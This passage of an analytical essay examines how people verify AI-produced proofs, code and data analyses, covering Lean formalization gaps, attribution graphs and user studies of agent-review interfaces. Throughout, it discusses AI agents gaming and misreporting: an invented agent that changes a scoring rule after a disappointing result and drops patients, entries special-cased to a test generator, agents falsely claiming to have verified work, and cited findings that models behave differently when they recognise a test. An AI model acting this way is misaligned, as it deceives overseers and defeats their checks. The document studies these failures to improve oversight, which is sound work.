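The definitions needed to state a theorem formally often don't exist yet. According to a Xena post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, currently needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them.

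In other cases, the paper's main claim isn't formalized at all. Of 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but an interface that put a "checked in Lean" badge beside each of the 290 papers would mislead readers about 13% of them.

### Why the check stops at meaning

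Kallel and El Louadi base their view of the second question on the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 argument about computer programs. A formal proof relates one formal object to another, such as a program to its specification. It can't establish that the specification correctly describes something outside the formal system, which in Fetzer's case was the behaviour of a physical machine. In mathematics, the specification has to describe the question that mathematicians have in mind.

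Kallel and El Louadi argue that this leads to a regress. Suppose someone wants a program to check that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q. The program can only compare formal texts, so somebody first has to write Q formally, as S′. Checking that S′ means the same as Q is then the original problem again. The regress ends only when somebody judges, without a formal check, that a formal text has the right meaning. The challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis is an S′, and the comparison programs were useful only because experts had already judged that the file had the right meaning.

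The regress argument seems sound, but it shows only that the judgement can't be a formal derivation, not that it must be human, as Kallel and El Louadi conclude. A language model can also make informal judgements about meaning, and whether they are good enough depends on how often they are wrong.

A formal proof can also be evidence, though not conclusive, that the statement it proves has the intended meaning. For example, Xena describes Axiom's proof as by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification of finite simple groups is correct. The theorem lists all of these groups, so a faulty definition would probably make the list wrong and the theorem impossible to prove. A proof is much weaker evidence when a mistake could make the claim easier to prove.

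Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which no program can solve. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

Kallel and El Louadi also give reviewers a checklist of six ways a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Five of them have counterparts in the invented overnight run.

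| Mismatch | Example from mathematics | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| "For every" and "there is" in the wrong order | A proof about packing spheres allowed a different constant for each packing, when one constant should have worked for all. | For every data set, there is some scoring rule under which the new predictor wins. |
| A substitute for the intended claim | The same project proved a bound for finite containers in place of the usual limit, and said so. | A higher score stands in for better treatment. |
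| A local definition | OpenAI's Connes file has its own definition of the conjecture's main condition. | The agent decides what counts as a complete record. |
| A narrower range | That definition considers only some of the objects it might need to cover. | The result covers 1,688 of 1,900 patients. |
| A faulty encoding | A theorem about NP depends on a locally defined NP. | A blank that means "stopped taking the drug" becomes "missing". |

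The sphere-packing project was a careful, years-long effort to check a proof of the Kepler conjecture, so these mistakes aren't peculiar to AI.

### Where the Connes dispute stands

In the sixth mismatch, the constructed objects meet a condition formally but perhaps not in the intended sense. Kallel and El Louadi put the Connes dispute in this category. Within a day of OpenAI's release, a critic claimed that the groups it constructs fail one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted this, and others found an apparent error in the critique, which looked machine-generated. Four weeks later, no specialist had read the 223 lines and publicly explained what they mean. Some people asked language models which side was right.

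This objection may be easier to answer than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. They report that the disputed condition is part of the formal theorem and is defined in the standard way. In that case, Lean has already checked that the groups satisfy it. A critic would have to show that one of the 22 local definitions is wrong, and could do so without reading the proof.

By September 10, the refutation of the conjecture no longer depended on OpenAI's proof. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, report that a mathematician named Zhou, with help from an OpenAI model, had independently constructed a different pair of groups that refutes it. OpenAI's theorem is stronger because it provides an infinite family of such groups, but nobody had independently reproduced the infinite family. Their collection includes only one assessment of OpenAI's result,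 which was favourable. Sienicki and Sienicki contributed to the reviews they summarise, so theirs isn't an outside opinion.

Their audit also shows how human reading can fail. In an early review of another of the ten results, the reviewers thought they had found a serious error in a formula. They had worked from text extracted from a PDF, and the extraction software had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. An interface should therefore show reviewers the original of any formula they have to judge.

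### Having another AI read the statement back

If few experts can read Lean, an AI can translate the statement back into ordinary mathematics for the others. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that does this. Anyone can propose a theorem for AI agents to prove. Before the agents start, one AI drafts the formal statements, and a separate AI, given only the Lean code and its definitions, writes out what the code literally asserts. A person then compares this *back-translation* with the original and has to confirm each statement individually. Agents can later add any number of intermediate steps without human review, because Lean checks those.

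Hiding the original matters because an AI that knows what a statement should mean may simply repeat that meaning. In one example, the back-translation of a statement about products of whole numbers specifies that the statement includes the case n = 0, that either of two sets may be empty, and that the sets need not be related. A person can compare these details with the source without knowing Lean.

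Such checks are needed. Chen and colleagues cite an automated audit that judged only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the original.

The method is weakest when both AI systems make the same mistake. In the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the first AI fails to exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. If the second AI then translates the Lean statement as "for all positive whole numbers", the back-translation matches the original and the person approves it. Even a correct back-translation could leave the error unnoticed, since some mathematicians read "for all natural numbers" as excluding 0.

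Suppose 10 of 100 formal statements are wrong. If the second AI independently hides one error in ten, one wrong statement gets through. If it shares the first AI's misconception in six of the ten cases, at least six get through, and the person is more confident in all of them. Chen and colleagues don't measure how often two systems share a misconception, but it seems more likely when both come from the same company or learned from similar text.

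A reviewer can reduce the risk with checks that don't depend on translation. One is to use Lean to test a new definition on familiar cases, such as a group that has the required property and one that lacks it. Another is to have agents try to disprove the statement, which Prove2Me allows. An attempt to disprove the faulty Fermat statement would quickly find the zeros, but this kind of check wouldn't reveal that a true statement is too narrow.

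### Certain but not understood

The unit-distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, and most mathematicians expected the answer to be only slightly more than n. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found arrangements with many more pairs. On the same day, five mathematicians published what they called a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the argument. They traced its main ideas to earlier work, and one of them later calculated an explicit constant. Other mathematicians could use the published version both to check the result and to learn from it.

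The Riemann proof came with nothing similar. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had a written version but considered it unreadable. Alpöge put its length at about 60,000 pages, after first joking that it was over 250,000.

Rubinstein soon began a guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. The November 22 version has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and derives that inequality from thirteen further claims that it doesn't fully prove. The guide was readable despite these gaps, whereas almost nobody could read the complete proof. On December 1, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge for a talk on the proof.

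An unreadable proof is enough for some purposes. If it proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, every result already shown to follow from the hypothesis would be proven too. But someone who wants to adapt the proof's method to another problem needs an explanation of how it works. This is Srivastava's distinction between truth as a verdict and truth as insight.

Readers may also wrongly assume that a Lean proof verifies the argument in the paper beside it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI may repair or replace a faulty argument while producing a proof that Lean accepts. The theorem in Lean is then correct, but the paper people read may still contain the fault. A view should therefore mark which of the paper's statements Lean has checked and whether the formal proof follows the written argument.

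Formal checking can also help people understand. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about one of his own proofs and asked for a formal check. A team used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it, according to slides from Lean (2026). Scholze compared Lean to an assistant for finding a way through a jungle. AI agents have also formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had understood since the 1990s. But Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to do the same, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, as reported in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

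### What carries over to code

Some software has a claim short enough to prove. In de Moura's talk *Lean* (2026), an AI translates zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and proves this:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for every compression level and all data under one gigabyte

This is much stronger than a set of tests, because it covers every possible file up to that size. But the formula would also be true of a program that compressed nothing and returned every file unchanged. It also doesn't show that other programs can open the compressed files. A reviewer has to notice what such a theorem leaves out and look for other evidence, such as the tests that the translated program also passed.

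Most code has no such theorem, and reviewers rely on tests. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, examined the five best entries in a competition to write fast code for a standard matrix calculation. Some participants had used AI agents, and one agent made over 1,500 submissions in two weeks. The winning entry was 107 times faster than the reference program. All five had passed every accuracy test. Fountoulakis and colleagues ran them on 1,050 new test cases from the competition's generator, under the same accuracy rules. The winner failed 155, the others failed between 3 and 357, and the reference program failed none.

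The winner is unlikely to have passed all 34 of the competition's tests by luck. If it had failed 15% of the time on those tests as well, its chance of passing them all would have been about 0.4%. Four of the five entries contained special code for the kinds of matrices that the generator produced. Passing the existing tests showed little about how the programs behaved outside them, as with the silent changes that Sun and colleagues planted in programs. A review tool can at least run new tests that the agent has never seen and compare the results with those of a trusted older program.

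### What carries over to the overnight analysis

In data analysis, even less of the claim is formal. *Type checks*, which confirm that a program uses each kind of data correctly, could show that every score in the overnight run is a number, but they would also pass with the wrong patients. The table splits the verdict from the evening's request into what software can check and what it can't.

| Part of the claim | What software can check | What the pharmacologist must judge |
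|---|---|---|
| The new predictor "beats" the old one. | The script applies the scoring rule exactly as written. | Does this rule reward what matters for treatment? |
| "The old one" | The agent's version agrees with the original program on new test patients. | Is the original suitable for this drug? |
| "For the patients who will get this drug" | The final table has all 1,900 patients, or a list of those missing. | Does a blank field justify leaving someone out? |
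| "By enough to publish" | The gain exceeds a threshold set in advance. | Is the threshold high enough? |

The challenge file is worth copying too. In the evening, the pharmacologist could write ten lines specifying the patients, the scoring rule, the facts given to both predictors and the smallest gain worth publishing. The software would store these lines where the agent can't change them. In the morning, the software would compare them with the script that produced the 4.1 points and report that 212 patients were missing and the scoring rule had changed. The pharmacologist would start with those two differences, however many steps the agent took.

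The report could also use the verdict categories from a tool for checking proofs in statistics papers. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes AI agents that translate a paper's proofs into Lean and give each result one of four labels: verified, verified on named conditions, issue found, or unfinished. The agents compare each formal statement with the paper before trying to prove it, and software later confirms that the statement hasn't changed. In three published papers with known errors, the tool found each error at the step identified in the published correction. When the same language model worked without this procedure, it reported some claims as proved although it had proved only narrower versions.

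The overnight result could at most be labeled "verified on named conditions." The script may compute the gain of 4.1 points correctly, but only if a blank field makes a record unusable and the new scoring rule is the right one. A proof assistant can't find out what the hospital's staff meant when they left a field blank. If both conditions were written beside the number, the pharmacologist would know what to look up.

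## Showing the computation inside a model

Reviewers rarely need to know what happened inside the model to judge the overnight run. If the old predictor wins with the 212 patients and the first scoring rule restored, the pharmacologist can reject the analysis without knowing why the model changed the rule. But a company that wants to let the same model run such analyses unsupervised has to judge the model as well as its results. It would want to know whether the model changes scoring rules because of extreme patients or because of disappointing scores.

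The log doesn't contain the answer, and the reasoning text may not either. The company could rerun the night many times with a flattering first score and see whether the model still changes the rule. Rerunning is probably the best place to start, but the results can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, models sometimes represent a test internally as "fake" or "fictional". Suppressing these representations can bring out malicious behaviour that the test would have missed.

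A large model computes millions of numbers for every word, far too many to show a reviewer. Even with more time, a reviewer would learn little from them, because a single artificial neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore translate the numbers into *features*, which are patterns across many neurons. A training procedure finds these patterns, and they often match concepts such as "Texas".

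An *attribution graph* estimates how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses one to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the simplified graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also uses a more direct path that skips Texas.

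The finished diagram has only a handful of boxes. Getting there takes four steps, and evidence can disappear at each of them.

### A readable stand-in for the model

Language models have two main kinds of layer: attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and *MLP* layers, which process the information at each token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the output of the MLP layers from features, with a penalty for using many features at once. For Haiku, this network had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Replacing the MLP layers with this network gives a *replacement model*.

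The best replacement model for a smaller research model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the features failed to reproduce. The replacement's outputs then match the original's exactly, but the two models may still compute them in different ways.

The second step is to compute the links. The link from a feature s to a later feature t is

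A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight that connects it to t. The links into a feature add up to its total input, so an analyst can see how much each source contributed.

The addition works only because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention layers, which select the earlier words the model uses. The graph therefore shows what information moved between words, but not why. When Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer to a feature that marks text following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

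The graph also leaves out inactive features by default. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. If the model makes up facts about a person it doesn't know, an analyst needs to know why those features stayed inactive, which a graph of only active features can't show.

### Error nodes and scores

The graph represents whatever the features failed to reproduce as *error nodes*, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs or label. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from, but the analyst could at least see from the graph that the explanation was missing.

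Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains. *Completeness* is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or prompt words instead of error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. *Replacement* is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through any error node. Suppose a prompt word activates a feature, which activates the output, and errors supply 20% of the input at both steps. Completeness is 0.80, but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, for a sentence about telephone interviews, scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

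Neither score covers the frozen attention layers, so a graph could score well and still skip the interesting part of the computation.

### How pruning can hide a cause

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The third step, pruning, ranks nodes by their influence on the output along all paths. Let A now be the table of all link strengths, ignoring plus and minus signs and scaled so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The total influence is then

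B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers direct links, A² covers paths of two links, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. By default, the program keeps the most influential nodes up to 80% of the total influence, and then the most influential links among them up to 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary, and show what different node thresholds do to one graph:

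| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

An invented graph shows how the default can mislead. The overnight agent is about to write either "switch" or "keep" for the scoring rule. The model scores each word and picks the one with the higher score. "Keep" scores 8.1, while "switch" gets 10.0 from the thirteen features that link directly to it.

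| Feature | Added to "switch" | Share of influence | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme patients | 5.0 | 50% | Kept |
| Scoring rules | 1.8 | 18% | Kept |
| Revising a plan | 1.2 | 12% | Kept |
| Ten features for disappointing results | 0.2 each, 2.0 together | 2% each, 20% together | All removed |

The three strongest features reach exactly 80%, so the program removes the other ten. The analyst sees mainly "extreme patients", which is the reason the agent gave. But without the ten weak features, "switch" would score 8.0 and the model would write "keep". Turning off only "scoring rules" or only "revising a plan" wouldn't change the word the model writes.

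The order of the steps also affects which features remain. If the analyst had combined the ten features before pruning, the group would have ranked second with 20%. The same rule would have kept it and removed the two features below it.

Real replacement models do split concepts like this. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features also became narrower as the replacement model grew. A larger replacement model usually leaves less unexplained, but it may also divide one cause into more pieces for pruning to remove. A single link can also hide several causes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) points out that dozens of attention components can affect one link.

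An interface could reduce the danger by showing a box that summarizes the features it removed, such as "10 features, 20% of influence, mostly about disappointing results".

### Grouping features under one label

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so in the fourth step analysts group similar features by hand into *supernodes*. For example, the research model, which is smaller than Haiku, completes the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to different forms of the word "digital". The analysts grouped them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here.

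A label can be wrong even if the grouping is sensible. Ameisen and colleagues first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. They could check this against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A similar mistake in a label for disappointing results would be harder to find, because nobody can list every text about them.

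The final diagrams also leave out parts that the analysts consider boring, even if the model's behaviour depends on them. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, so a completeness score of 0.70 for the pruned graph doesn't apply to the few boxes that most readers see. Those boxes still need the sufficiency test for summaries, which checks whether a model that works differently in an important way could produce the same diagram.

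### Changing a feature and watching the output

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and analysts test it by changing features in that model. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the feature labels and groups before measuring the results, so they couldn't adjust their interpretation to fit.

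Such tests have weaknesses. Turning a feature off often doesn't change the model's answer, so analysts set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The experiment's design almost guarantees some direct effects between features, so a change in the model's answer is better evidence.

The results can also be only partly right. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. Across 20 prompts, a feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of turning it off. The links are informative on average, but a reviewer shouldn't rely on any one of them without a test.

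The company judging the overnight agent could suppress all ten "disappointing result" features as the model chooses whether to keep or change the rule. If the model then wrote "keep", the first score had probably influenced its decision to change the rule. But the experiment wouldn't show whether the new rule suits the patients.

### What later work has added

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that the manual work takes one to two hours per graph. Each graph explains only one output token, so even one graph for each of the overnight run's 400 steps would take 400 to 800 hours. In their automatic version, a language model describes each feature and then groups the descriptions. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one, or at most about $240 for 400 graphs of these sizes.

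On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the automatic version found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the right feature was in the pruned graph but the language model had left it out. In arithmetic, the automatic version's labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Patel and colleagues also used a language model to pick 10 of 1,000 labelled graphs for people to read, and found two of them interesting. Picking graphs for people to read may be the most realistic use for now, since missing one does little harm when the aim is to find ideas. All of these results are from Gemma 2 2B, a very small model.

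In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's labels for groups with an expert's. They scored each label by how well another model could use it to predict the group's behavior. The language model's labels scored about the same as the expert's for predicting what a group responds to (0.77 and 0.78), and higher for predicting which words it promotes (0.81 and 0.65). However, the comparison covered only eight groups, and the language model had 20 attempts at each label, of which only the highest-scoring was kept. They also tested their automatic groups by turning them off. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

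Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, simplify graphs by grouping features according to how they respond to extra prompts. The resulting graphs score about 0.54 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share and explore model internals.

Since Anthropic released its tools in 2025, anyone has been able to create and explore graphs of several open models on Neuronpedia. The pharmacologist can't do this for a commercial model whose internals are private. In April 2026, the site added graphs that include attention for one small open model. A user can click on an attention node to see which features made the model attend from one word to another (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). This begins to fill the gap in the multiple-choice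 example. *CircuitKIT* (2026) places graphs from different methods or random starting points side by side, so an analyst can see which parts depend on an arbitrary choice.

The size of the graphs remains a problem. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the default pruning thresholds to an image generator and still had a median of 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features.

Other tools from 2026 don't use a graph. The *Jacobian lens*, from the same work as the "fake" and "fictional" findings, lists the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to write, now or later. It has shown a model detecting a bug in code it was reading. But it mostly covers concepts that fit in a single token, and *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that it reveals which concepts are present, not how the model computed them. Anthropic has also trained Claude to describe its internal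 states in sentences. Nobody can check these descriptions directly, so a second copy of Claude tries to reconstruct the internal state from the text. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains the information, but a human reader could still misunderstand it.

### When to stop drilling down

No published user study seems to have tested whether expert analysts judge a model more accurately when they have an attribution graph. The closest studies concern single features in image models. The study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) started with 21 participants, covered only two features and took them 25 minutes on average. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people rated how interpretable individual visual concepts were. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this is the developers' own impression.

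An earlier proposal by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal also relies on users' satisfaction. An explanation of a complex model has to be simpler than the model, so it may hide something important. They suggest making the explanation interactive, so that users can keep investigating until they are satisfied with their understanding. A user could ask for more detail, ask why the model didn't give a different answer, or change the input. In their example, a user worries that an image classifier is recognising a fish by its background, so the user removes the background and runs the classifier again.

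That experiment could prove the user wrong, but asking for more detail often can't. An analyst who clicks on "extreme patients" in the invented graph will find more about extreme patients, but not the ten removed features. The analyst may also stop after one click because the explanation matches what the agent wrote. Weld and Bansal themselves cite evidence that people prefer simple explanations even when a more complicated one is more probable, and that explaining a claim makes it seem more likely to be true.

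Their definition of an intelligible model suggests a better rule for when to stop. They call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing an input feature will change its output, and can reliably adjust that response. An interface could apply this to internal features by having analysts write down a prediction before each experiment and counting how many come true. In the invented graph, the three visible features add up to 8.0, less than the 8.1 for "keep", so an analyst who relied on them would predict the wrong word.

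## Testing whether an interface helps reviewers find errors

A designer can test whether a review interface works by giving people runs with known errors and counting how many they catch. Few have done this, and most studies of the tools described so far measured how quickly people found facts or, as with Atlas, how transparent they thought the tool was. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, is an exception. It reports three studies of 12 people each, and participants in the last two had to decide whether an agent's answer was right.

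### Three studies of one web agent

All three studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent browses the web for a user. Its ordinary interface shows the plan, every action with a short explanation, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser. Participants and the agent together failed in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

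The missed errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart contained two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

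The second study tested three shorter presentations of a finished run. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *citation* design was a short written answer with links to screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
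|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Each design came with its own three tasks, so the specification may look best because its tasks were easier. People used the flowchart to judge a list of hikes in Yellowstone and the specification to judge a list of gyms in West Virginia. The scoring also differed. An answer of "insufficient information" counted as catching the error on both of the citation design's wrong answers, but on only one of the two for each other design. Even without these problems, a gap of 9 against 15 out of 23 could easily be chance (p is about 0.14 in a simple exact test).

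### The "reasonable process" trap

The participants' explanations are more informative than their scores. Six of the 12 accepted a wrong answer because they thought the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Another believed the result because the steps seemed logical.

A flowchart of the overnight run would encourage reviewers to make the same mistake. It might read "clean the data, fit both predictors, score them, compare", which is what a good analyst would do, but the error is in how the agent cleaned the data. A sensible plan is weak evidence that a result is correct, because agents often plan well and then get one step wrong.

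The specification, which removed the process altogether, didn't work either. Participants using it went back to the full list of steps eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design. One said the context felt "very torn apart".

### The final interface

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked the specification to the full list of steps. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant action and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot. Requirements had a green tick if the agent had met them, a yellow question mark if their status was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted them.

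Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
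| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The second and third rows aren't in the paper, but they follow from its averages for each kind of answer. People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary one. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary interface.

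People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, although the 95% interval includes zero. The change in confidence is more worrying. People using the ordinary interface were clearly less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. This difference disappeared with the new interface, so a manager could no longer use low confidence to decide which approvals need a second look. HANSEL's users also became more confident without a clear gain in accuracy.

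The green ticks may be partly responsible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues placed them by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident". The study didn't test the interface without ticks, so their effect is unknown.

An agent's own checks are a poor basis for a green tick. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten command-line agents, which checked their finished work more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right in 93% of cases, but many wrong results passed. A red cross from the agent is therefore more reliable than a green tick. In the overnight run, "the agent's own script found 1,688 rows" would be a better label than a tick beside "data cleaned".

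### Building a test with seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a mistake that a tester places in a run to see whether reviewers find it. The runs should be as long and messy as those the reviewers will face at work. The software should produce the summaries and ticks itself, because a test with ticks placed by hand shows only how well the design could work, not how well the product does.

The record must also contain some sign of each error, or no interface could reveal it. Real failed runs usually do contain one. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

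The same study examined 44 runs in which a check had gone wrong and traced the errors to five origins: 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective briefs. A test should include errors from several of these origins, because reviewers find each kind in a different place. The table adds two kinds of error that these five categories can miss.

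| Kind of error | How a tester could seed it in the invented run |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision | The agent drops everyone with a blank field. |
| Fabrication | The report gives a published accuracy for the old predictor that no source contains. |
| Corrupted handoff | One agent passes on the table of 1,688 patients as the complete data. |
| Misread observation | The agent reads "dose unchanged" as a dose of zero. |
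| Defective brief | The instructions to a second agent leave out the patients' other drug. |
| Omission | The report doesn't mention that the scoring rule changed. |
| False claim of checking | The report says that a second script confirmed every result, but no such script exists. |

A false claim about what was verified matters even when the result is right. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that found the correct title of an essay but falsely reported that it had verified every condition in the question. Many of the AI models that reviewed this run found no error, apparently because the answer was correct.

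Test designers can easily forget to include omissions, which reviewers find hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The errors in an early version were too easy to find, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting text. The best system then caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system mentioned that it was missing.

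Human reviewers also miss most seeded errors. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, peer reviewers found only 25% to 33% of the flaws researchers had planted in manuscripts, and trained reviewers did little better.

The test should also include errors that only an expert could recognise. If it contains only errors that software can find, it measures the part of the job that least needs an expert. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed three real experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors, often those that needed scientific judgement or a look at the plots.

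After inserting the errors, the tester should rerun everything that depends on them. If the tester changes the number of dropped patients in the report but not in the table, reviewers can find the mismatch without understanding the analysis. A second expert should then confirm that each one is an error. Litvak only spot-checked the 100 errors and admits some unease about this.

### Correct runs, time limits and confidence

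About half of the runs should contain no seeded error, and reviewers shouldn't know how many contain one. Otherwise they can do well by being suspicious of everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones. In the overnight example, one of the correct runs could also drop 212 records, but only because they are duplicates. A reviewer who rejects any run with missing records would get this one wrong.

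In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used controls like these with 36 people and a coding agent. The agent delivered correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the checks, or code that visibly failed. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't expose the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A test with only visible failures would have greatly overstated these reviewers' ability to find errors.

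Each reviewer should use both interfaces but never see the same run twice, and each run should appear equally often in both. Half of the reviewers should start with the new interface, because people improve with practice. Zhao and colleagues set up their AgentGUI study this way. In the second Magentic-UI study, each design had its own tasks, so the results are hard to interpret.

The time limit should match the real job and be the same for both interfaces. Participants in the final Magentic-UI study had a browser, and many did the task themselves instead of reviewing the agent's work. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in ordinary use, so the two interfaces may have looked more alike in the study than they otherwise would. A pharmacologist couldn't redo a night's analysis in 20 minutes.

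For each run, the reviewer should give a verdict, a confidence rating, and the location of any error with a short reason. Without the reason, someone who rejects the overnight run because of an ugly chart would get credit for finding the missing patients.

### Separating errors caught from good work rejected

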